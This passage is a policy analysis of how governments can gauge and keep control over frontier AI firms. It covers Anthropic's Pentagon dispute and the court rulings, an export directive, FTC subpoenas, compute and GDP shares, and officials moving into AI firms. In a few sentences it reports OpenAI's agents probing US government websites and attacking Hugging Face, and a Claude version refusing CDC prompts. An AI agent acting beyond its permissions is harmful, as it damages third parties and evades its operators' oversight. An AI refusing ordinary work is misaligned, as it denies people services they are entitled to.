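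Amodei replied that the restrictions were based on knowledge of how the models behave. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would be weak protection for Americans.

Anthropic also argued that the restrictions existed only in the contract and gave it no practical power over operations. The firm could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

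The two sides disagreed most deeply about who should set limits where the law has not caught up with the technology, and no court has settled that question. The judges had to decide the narrower question of whether the government could treat a supplier's openly stated limits as a security risk.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, though news accounts often describe only one. The courts reached opposite results partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

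| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously altering or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously altering or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Did the court require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the court find retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
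| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

The California court had suspended the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August it found the justification for them weak. The only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and the government had since retreated from its central claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went beyond what the statute allowed. The court concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

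The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more willing to defer to the military. On 8 April it weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in wartime procurement, and refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It did speed up the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives a hearing date of 19 May.

In September, Judges Katsas and Rao held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, though they accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. They were worried about future versions, which the military would need and Anthropic would train. An incident in 2025 gave this worry some support, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. On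 free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of limits that a government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives examples of how far the majority's reasoning could reach. Under that reasoning, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government a service and so count as a supply-chain risk.

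Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant rehearings.

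Assessors should check this case against the court documents, because secondary accounts contain errors. The Clearinghouse's summary appears to reverse Henderson's dissent, and Blanche described the April order as a "stay" when the court had refused one. Even sources close to the record differ on the date of the Pentagon's removal memo. The California court gives 5 March, while Bot Mutiny gives 6 March in its account of the appeals court's opinion.

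### What kind of refusal was it?

Anthropic's refusal was on the lowest step of the scale, because nobody had ordered it to drop the two restrictions. The Pentagon had proposed a contract term, which a company may decline. The Defense Production Act might have turned the proposal into a binding order, but Hegseth never used it. If he had, and the courts had upheld the order, Anthropic's decision to obey or defy it would have been a real test of the government's control.

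The designation penalized Anthropic for its refusal, but it mostly bound the Pentagon and its contractors, which had to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and did not cut off the military during the transition, so its conduct after March also counts as lawful contest, whichever court was right about the government's motives.

The dispute is still some evidence about control, because it shows that the firm could afford to refuse a large customer with great power over it. By the time of the September ruling, the firm's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion, which made the majority sceptical that the label had done it much harm. Refusing contract terms is ordinary behaviour, but procurement gives a government less leverage over a firm that loses almost nothing by refusing.

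The September ruling may also make this sign harder to read. If officials can label any supplier that insists on limits, fewer suppliers will insist. Refusals would then become rarer even though the state had no more control over what matters, such as unreleased models. An assessor should not treat a year with few refusals as evidence of obedience if firms have learned to avoid arguments about contracts.

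### The export directive of June

The same firm behaved differently when it received a binding order. Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's export directive, which arrived on 12 June 2026, but switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Customers waited 19 days to get Fable 5 back.

Anthropic refused a government demand in February but complied with another in June, so its refusal was a poor guide to how it would respond later. Its values and leaders had hardly changed in less than four months, and the difference lay mainly in what the government demanded. In February the Pentagon wanted the firm to agree to drop the two restrictions. The government punished the refusal severely, by trying to cut the firm off from every federal agency and military contractor, but it never ordered the firm to drop them. In June the Commerce Department issued a binding order, and wilful breaches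 of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

An export control also affects the private customers on whom Anthropic mostly depends, and it is easier to enforce because it forbids something. An order under the Defense Production Act to supply a version of Claude without restrictions would have been harder to enforce, because Anthropic's staff would have had to train or adjust the model, and only they would have known how well they had done the work. Apple's engineers were in a similar position in 2016.

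The export directive was imprecise, however, because it was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off American customers. The episode also provides little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to an order that threatened its survival. Losing two products for under three weeks harms a firm, but an order to delete a model's weights or stop training its successor would give it much stronger reasons to resist.

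### Demands for information

A firm's response to a subpoena can reveal trouble early, because it shows whether the firm will tell the state things it would rather keep private. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic had made no reported statement by 17 October.

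A promise of this kind is easy to make, so it is barely evidence of obedience. An objection isn't evidence of defiance either, because a firm that receives such a demand can normally file a public request within 20 days asking the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the firm still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and continued refusal becomes defiance only after the judge has ruled.

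California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so state investigators can reach its staff and records without federal help. Two investigations of related events also make it riskier for the firm to answer selectively, because officials who share documents may notice if it tells one of them less than the other.

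Firms usually answer subpoenas in private, so the investigating agency is best placed to measure compliance. It should count the requests the firm answered fully by the agreed date, those it answered late and those it never answered. Suppose a demand contains 60 requests, and the firm answers 45 on time, ten after a reminder and five not at all. The on-time rate of 75 per cent might be normal for a demand of that size, but an assessor should look first at the five missing answers. The firm may just be badly organised if they concern old marketing plans, but if all five concern what its internal models can do, the pattern is much more worrying than the overall rate.

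The agency can also check the firm's answers against records the firm does not control, such as cloud bills or the logs of a company its agents attacked. A few contradictions may be mistakes, but repeated ones that favour the firm would suggest concealment.

### Late disclosure

A firm can withhold information that no one has demanded. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, reached US government websites and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Associated Press reported that the agents probed the American sites in the summer. OpenAI disclosed this in September, so the public seems to have learned of it weeks later.

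That interval is a poor measure of a firm's candour because it combines the time the firm takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to report it. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents finished on 13 July and the victim went public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the firm did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Those seven days show that OpenAI was slow to detect what its systems were doing, not that it hid anything. A state should also worry, though, about a firm that learns of its agents' attack after the victim does.

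The better measure is the number of days between when the firm discovers an incident and when it tells the affected government. If a firm's security team finds on 1 August that an agent has entered a ministry's website, and the firm tells the ministry on 29 August, the delay is 28 days, regardless of when the agent got in or when newspapers heard about it. For OpenAI's government incidents, officials can establish both dates from the firm's internal tickets and their own correspondence.

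Existing laws offer some baselines for reporting times. American defence contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident after discovering it, and European companies have the same time to report most breaches of personal data. California's frontier AI law allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A delay of 28 days would be long by any of these standards. But California's definition of a critical safety incident covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not include an agent that merely probes a website.

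Where a late disclosure belongs on the scale depends on whether the firm had a legal duty to report and why it waited. A firm that waits a month when it has no duty to report is unhelpful but not disobedient. Missing a legal deadline because lawyers are still checking the facts is slow compliance. It is concealment if managers know about the incident and the duty but hold back the report until after a product launch or a vote in Congress. Internal messages about why the firm waited would therefore be the most valuable evidence.

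Australia would find it harder than the United States to obtain such messages. OpenAI is not based there, so Australia depends more on the firm's willingness to tell it what happened.

### Where the cases fall

| Case | What the firm did | Place on the scale | Evidence of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Asked a court to cancel an order, a day before the extended deadline | Suing while obeying | None |
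| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Kept two restrictions on the use of Claude | Declining contract terms | Almost none |
| Anthropic's lawsuits, from March 2026 | Challenged two designations without cutting off the military | Suing while obeying | None, or slightly reassuring |
| Export directive, June 2026 | Objected, then did more than the order required | Not a refusal | Evidence that the state had control |
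| FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | OpenAI promised to cooperate | No known refusal | None so far |
| California's subpoena | OpenAI received a demand for information | No known refusal | None so far |
| OpenAI's late disclosure, 2026 | Told the public about incidents after a delay | Possibly slow compliance; concealment only if it knowingly breached a duty | Weak until officials establish the dates |
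| SpaceX and Dragon, June 2025 | Musk threatened to withdraw a spacecraft, then relented | Threatening to withdraw a service | Moderate, because NASA had no ready substitute |

None of these firms is known to have ignored a final order. This offers limited reassurance, because the government has rarely given an AI firm an order that the firm badly wanted to disobey. The June directive is the nearest example, and it lasted less than three weeks. The most alarming entry in the table is about a rocket company, and it did not involve a breach of any order.

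## How to measure a firm's share of national compute and output

A government may have full legal power over an AI firm but hesitate to use it because of the economic damage. Two shares help show how close a firm is to being protected in this way. Its compute share is the fraction of the country's AI computing capacity it can use, which affects how easily a rival or the state could take over its work. Its output share is the fraction of gross domestic product (GDP) it produces, which is roughly what the country would lose directly if the firm stopped operating.

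### Compute a firm owns, rents and can redirect

Researchers often count AI compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last two columns below divide those estimates by the world's working capacity, which Epoch puts at about 16 million H100 equivalents if new chips take three months to install and about 12 million if they take six.

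| Developer | Compute in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

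These are shares of world capacity. Calculating a national share requires a count of the chips in the United States, and no complete public count seems to exist. If three-quarters of the 16 million were in the United States (an assumed figure), including all those OpenAI uses, OpenAI's national share would be about 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent worldwide.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, mostly from large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch gives Meta about 10 per cent, which leaves about 61 per cent for the other four. That is hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's figure of more than two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone.

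Renting compute makes a firm easier to control because the state can act through the companies that own the data centres. Anthropic rents from a competitor, xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google is in a stronger position because its parent company owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

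An assessor should also ask how much compute the firm could redirect in a crisis, because it may not control all the chips that run its models. For example, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI may be unable to move the chips Microsoft is using to research. Including or excluding such arrangements changes a developer's total compute by about 10 to 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

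A firm can also gain research capacity without obtaining more chips. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If it switched off its products, it could roughly double the compute available for research, but it would lose most of its revenue. Customers would notice a shutdown immediately, but they might not notice if research's share of compute rose gradually from 50 to 70 per cent, so an inspector should ask for the split every quarter.

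The state itself has far less computing capacity. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the US government uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work. OpenAI was using about 39 times as much computing power. The government may also have classified machines, and it can rent more capacity, though often from the same cloud companies as the AI firms. This gap would matter if the state had to take over a model. Serving OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 took about 870,000 H100 equivalents, or nearly 20 El Capitans. A government that seized the model's weights but not the data centres could run it for only a small fraction of those customers.

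### Why value added is the right numerator

GDP is the total value added in a country, so a firm's share of output should be calculated from its value added rather than its revenue. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays Amazon $55 of that for computing. The two firms' revenues add up to $155 for a service worth $100. Using value added avoids this double count by crediting Anthropic with $45 and Amazon and its suppliers with the other $55.

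Revenue is also a poor way to compare AI firms, because they can account for similar sales differently. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and then pays the cloud company. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of equivalent sales.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, makes a rough calculation possible. The firm earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That leaves $7.3 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* imply that American GDP over the same six months was about $16,100 billion. So:

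revenue share = 16.3 ÷ 16,100 = 0.10 per cent

value-added share ≈ 7.3 ÷ 16,100 = 0.05 per cent

The second figure is approximate. Anthropic also buys software, legal advice and marketing, which would lower it. National statisticians count the research and software that a firm makes for its own use as output, which would raise it, perhaps by several billion dollars. This second correction can be large for a firm that invests heavily. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and earned less than $4.6 billion. The crude method would therefore show negative output for that year, although Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold. Even with a generous allowance for research, its share of national output in the first half of 2026 was probably no more than about 0.1 per cent.

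### Run rates and market values

Public discussion usually relies on larger numbers. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Set against a US economy of roughly $31 trillion, its size in 2025, that is

65 ÷ 31,000 = 0.21 per cent.

Current-dollar GDP has since grown to about $33 trillion a year. It rose at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The share is still about 0.2 per cent.

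A run rate projects a firm's latest sales over a whole year, so it is much higher than booked revenue when the firm is growing fast. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to September, which implies about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. Multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion, but Anthropic booked only about $35 billion over the full year to September.

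Market value is even less suitable. It reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, whereas GDP measures one year's production.

| Measure of Anthropic | Amount | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Market value at the close on 19 November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 5.3% of a year's GDP |
| Run rate, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.21% |
| Revenue, year to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.11% |
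| Revenue minus compute, first half of 2026 | $7.3 billion | 0.05% of six months' GDP |

The top figure is about a hundred times the bottom one, though all four describe the same firm in the same year.

Even a firm's market value needs checking, because reports may use different share prices. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $2 trillion, while Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. These figures are consistent. At the offer price of $83, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, including employees' options and restricted stock. Those shares were worth about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50 and $1.75 trillion at the closing price of $97.17. Anthropic raised more than the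 $75 billion that SpaceX first raised in June, but SpaceX was still worth more at the close, at about $1.95 trillion.

Reports of Anthropic's spending plans are hard to reconcile. Its plan to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure almost certainly covers several years, although the Korea Times reported in September that the spending would come "in coming year". The sum is more than half of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch expects the whole world to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026, and Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the named contracts in the prospectus at about $637 billion in total, with one Google agreement running to 2033, and the Korea Times later put all commitments at nearly $900 billion.

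### How fast a share can grow

A share of 0.2 per cent is small, but it can grow quickly. The time it takes to reach a given level is

years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 0.2 to 5 per cent is a factor of 25. A firm that triples every year grows 27-fold in three years, so it gets there in about 2.9. A firm that grows tenfold a year needs only 1.4.

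Anthropic's recent growth falls between those rates. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates that the company's revenue rose 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026 and calls this a slowdown. A year of growth at that quarterly rate would multiply revenue by 4.4.

| Starting share | Growing 3× a year | Growing 4.4× a year | Growing 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
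| 0.2% (run rate) | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.05% (rough value added) | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |

The table is based on GDP that does not grow. If GDP grew 6 per cent a year in money terms, the 2.9 years would lengthen by about two months.

One starting figure is four times the other, but the choice between them makes a difference of only about a year. When growth is this fast, knowing whether it will continue is more useful to an assessor than measuring today's share precisely.

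### What would break the trend

Five per cent of American GDP is about $1.65 trillion a year, more than twice Walmart's sales. Several things could stop an AI firm's growth long before it reached that level.

Electric power is one limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, roughly a tenth of US electricity use. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

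The supply of chips also limits how fast AI firms can grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

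Revenue can grow faster than compute for a while. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. It therefore earned nearly four times as much per dollar of compute, an improvement it cannot repeat every year.

Customers can also leave. Anthropic's five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and many of its big clients have no long-term contract. Total demand is a more distant limit. Anthropic effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. But that figure is what people are paid to do the work now, and competition could push the price of AI doing it far lower. Thezvi attributes the slower third quarter partly to rivals'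 models catching up.

Falling prices make the output share harder to interpret. Suppose a firm cuts its price by 90 per cent and customers use five times as much. Its revenue and revenue share both halve, even though five times as much of the country's work now runs on its models. Assessors should track the volume of use alongside the dollar figures, because a firm can become indispensable while its output share falls.

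### Could a firm outgrow its own state?

The strongest argument for worrying about output shares is about countries. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He considers how one country might end up with more than 99 per cent of global output, but calls his ideas speculative and his conclusions "lightly held".

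The argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two economies follow the same path a year apart and output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large as the follower. But suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. The leader is then twice as large after 12 months and nearly five times as large after 21, because it grew faster during the year that still separates them.

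Trade and the spread of technology work against a leading firm's advantage. The leader makes money by selling its products abroad, where others can copy them. Its suppliers can demand part of the gains, especially if they make something it cannot easily replace, such as the machines used to manufacture advanced chips. But if the leader's AI improves much faster than others can copy it, the copies will be obsolete by the time they are ready. The leader could also sell its second-best systems and keep the best for itself.

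Much of the argument fails for a firm inside a functioning state. A country has its own territory, power stations and laws, while Anthropic has to buy almost everything it needs and spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. Forethought also sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, which would mean war if the target were a country. A state can stop a firm far more easily, without an army, by sending court officers or ordering the firm's landlords to cut it off.

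The effect of accelerating growth on a fixed lead does carry over. Cotra's argument about rival AI firms also relies on it. Legislatures and courts would not speed up along with the leading firm. To escape control, the firm would only need to become so valuable that the government no longer dared to act against it. That would not require most of the world's output, or even most of its own country's.

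### When states become unwilling to enforce

There is no known share of GDP at which governments stop trying to control a firm. In January 1982 AT&T, which was much larger relative to the economy than any AI developer is now, agreed to break itself up to settle a federal antitrust case. Its revenue was then almost 2 per cent of GDP, about nine times Anthropic's share by run rate. The Defense Department had urged the Justice Department to drop the case because military communications relied on AT&T's network, but the Justice Department went ahead.

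Banks with far smaller shares of output have escaped prosecution. In 2012 the Justice Department chose a $1.9 billion settlement over prosecuting HSBC for failing to stop money laundering. The following year Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the national economy. Officials worried that a bank's collapse could bring down others. But in 2014 BNP Paribas, a bank of similar size, pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid nearly $9 billion, and no financial crisis followed.

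Relying on a firm's taxes can also make a government reluctant to act against it. In Ireland, ten companies pay more than half of all corporation tax. When the European Commission decided in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion in unpaid tax, the Irish government joined Apple in fighting the decision, and they lost only in 2024. The American government does not depend on Anthropic in this way. The firm made its first operating profit, just under $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, the tax on that would be about $200 million at most, a tiny fraction of a federal budget of trillions. California may depend more on the firm because it taxes investment gains as ordinary income, and Anthropic's listing made thousands of employees millionaires.

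The stock market spreads a firm's losses more widely. Intropic, an analytics firm that the Korea Times cites, expects that by the end of the year index funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered. Many people's pensions will then depend a little on its survival, although its seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. The market could probably absorb the loss if Anthropic lost half its value. Investors would lose about $875 billion, which is probably less than they lost on the day Anthropic listed, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 2 per cent.

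Suppliers are a more concentrated interest. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private sale of shares alongside the listing, and several of them also sell it chips or computing. Those suppliers would lose both an investment and a customer if the government shut Anthropic down, and they have the money to lobby against that. The nearly $1 trillion that the world is investing in AI equals about 3 per cent of American GDP, many times what the AI developers produce. Not all of that investment should be counted as American output. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the AI investment in the United States went on imported goods, so its net contribution to growth was more modest.

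A better guide to a state's reluctance is the damage that enforcement would do, most of which may fall on the firm's customers. Suppose businesses producing 20 per cent of GDP rely on one firm's models and lose 5 per cent of their output for three months when the models go offline. The loss is

20% × 5% × ¼ of a year = 0.25 per cent of annual GDP,

or about $80 billion, five times the firm's own output if it has a value-added share of 0.05 per cent. If a rival could replace the models in two weeks, the loss would fall to about $13 billion. An assessor should therefore ask how quickly private customers could switch, as well as how quickly the government could.

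Officials' statements are the most direct evidence. If a regulator drops a case and says it did so to protect the economy, as Holder came close to doing, the firm's size is already affecting enforcement, whatever its share of GDP.

### Taxes, antitrust and the grid

A government that sees these shares rising can try to slow their growth. Taxing profits does little at the stage that matters most, because a fast-growing firm can spend its income on research and equipment and report almost no profit. A tax on computing or electricity use would be harder to avoid, but it would also burden smaller rivals.

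Antitrust law can reduce a firm's share directly but is usually slow. The AT&T case began in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. A firm that tripled in size every year for a decade would grow about 59,000-fold, though such growth may be impossible to sustain. Authorities can act faster by blocking a merger or an exclusive deal for chips. They should also look at alliances such as the one between Google and Anthropic. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing and competes with it. Together, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used about 17 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI.

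Limits on grid connections can work much sooner, because a data centre cannot run without power. In August 2026, Texas paused interconnection, the process of joining new sites to the grid. Such a pause can stop a firm from expanding in one state, but it does not shut down the data centres already running. The firm can also build in another state or generate its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

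A pause on new connections may even leave the leader with a larger share than it would otherwise have. Suppose one firm has 1 gigawatt connected, and its only rival has 0.3 gigawatts and is waiting to connect another 1. The leader has 77 per cent of their combined capacity. Its share would fall to 43 per cent if the rival's new site opened, but a pause keeps it at 77. A government that wants to limit the largest firm should therefore cap that firm's connections or let smaller rivals connect first.

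The power to reduce a data centre's existing supply is more useful in a confrontation. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. Using it to punish a disobedient firm would probably be unlawful, since it is meant for power shortages, but the equipment and procedures for cutting off a large data centre will already exist.

However, the federal government doesn't fully control this lever. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside the authority of federal energy regulators, so Washington might need the cooperation of Texan officials who want the investment. Their willingness to cooperate could change with public opinion. The Korea Times suggests that anger over AI arguably helped elect many Democrats sceptical of data centres in the November midterms.

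## How to track officials moving into the firm

A state's control over an AI firm depends on officials who understand the firm and are willing to act against it. The state can lose both that understanding and that willingness when officials take jobs at the firm. If a testing office's best evaluator joins the firm, the office immediately becomes worse at judging the firm's models, even if no one does anything wrong. Officials who hope to work for the firm may also go easy on it while they are still in government, perhaps without noticing.

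Better pay and faster hiring would help with the loss of expertise, and conflict-of-interest rules address favouritism. The two aims can conflict, because a lifetime ban on joining the firm would deter some of the people the government most needs to recruit.

### Three flows

An assessor should count moves from government to the firm separately from moves the other way. People who join the government from the firm may bring expertise it lacks, but they may also bring the firm's outlook, own shares in the firm or plan to return to it.

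Some people work for the government and a company at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who all kept their company jobs. The White House can also appoint "special government employees", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep private jobs. Elon Musk was one until the end of May 2025, while he was running SpaceX and xAI. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence on government, complains that President Trump has filled his council of science advisers with investors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI companies, is a member, according to Common Dreams.

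A count of departures from government will miss people who work for the government and the firm at the same time. An assessor needs a separate list of their names, the government information they can see and the decisions they have to stay out of.

### How to count departures

The assessor should first list the government offices that buy the firm's models, test them, or can give the firm orders. In the United States, for example, the Pentagon's AI office buys models, the testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency test them, and parts of the Commerce Department and Federal Trade Commission can give the firm orders. For each person who leaves one of these offices, the assessor should record their seniority, whether their work was technical, where they went, and whether they had recently handled anything involving their new employer.

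Tracking should leave out people who left government long ago. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. She came from Amazon, so the government did not lose an official to OpenAI. Counting only people who join the firm within two years of leaving government would exclude such cases.

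The next step is to divide the number of departures by the number of staff in the office. Suppose a testing office of 40 loses five people in a year to the firms it tests, and a department of 5,000 loses 50 to the same firms.

| | Testing office | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 5,000 |
| Departures to AI firms | 5 | 50 |
| Share of staff | 12.5% | 1% |
| Staff who can lead a test of a frontier model | 10 | 0 |
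| Of these, departures | 4 | 0 |

The testing office has lost four of the ten people who can lead a test. If each replacement takes nine months to hire and vet, the office loses three of the ten person-years of work it expected from its test leaders that year. The department probably loses a few lawyers, managers and press officers from each division, and it can cover for them.

A small office can also lose unusually many officials in one year by chance. If an average of two a year leave for AI firms, five or more will leave in about one year out of 20. A second such year in a row should therefore worry an assessor much more than the first.

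Departures among bank regulators provide a baseline. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with only 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. These figures imply that about 4 per cent of the earlier group and 14 per cent of the later one left each year. So a testing office that loses 12.5 per cent of its staff in a year is not extraordinary by recent standards, though the loss is more worrying if they all go to firms the office tests.

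### Cooling-off rules and recusals

American law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer rather than where they may work. They may never represent the employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, and the most senior have to wait two. But procurement law bars some officials who worked on contracts worth over $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year. In Britain, the government can make senior officials wait up to two years before starting a new job, and former ministers normally may not lobby the government for two years.

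These rules limit how former officials use their connections but do little about the expertise the government loses. A government evaluator who goes straight to an AI firm to design its internal tests would usually break none of the American rules.

Recusals, in which officials step aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, can give early warning of a departure. Federal employees must recuse themselves from matters affecting a company once they start seeking a job there. A recusal shows that the rules are working, but if six of an office's ten senior testers have recused themselves from one firm's models, the office may be unable to test those models properly.

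Agencies could also publish a record of when former employees contact them. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have to disclose when they plan to represent a company before it. Chicago Booth cites a count of 789 such notices in five years, more than half from former enforcement staff. A similar register for former government AI testers would show whether the firm was using them to deal with their old colleagues.

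### Evidence from other industries

Companies that hire former officials are partly paying for whom they know. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, measured the value of these connections by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a connection but kept their knowledge of law and procedure. The lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent and did not recover. The drop was larger if the senator had been more powerful.

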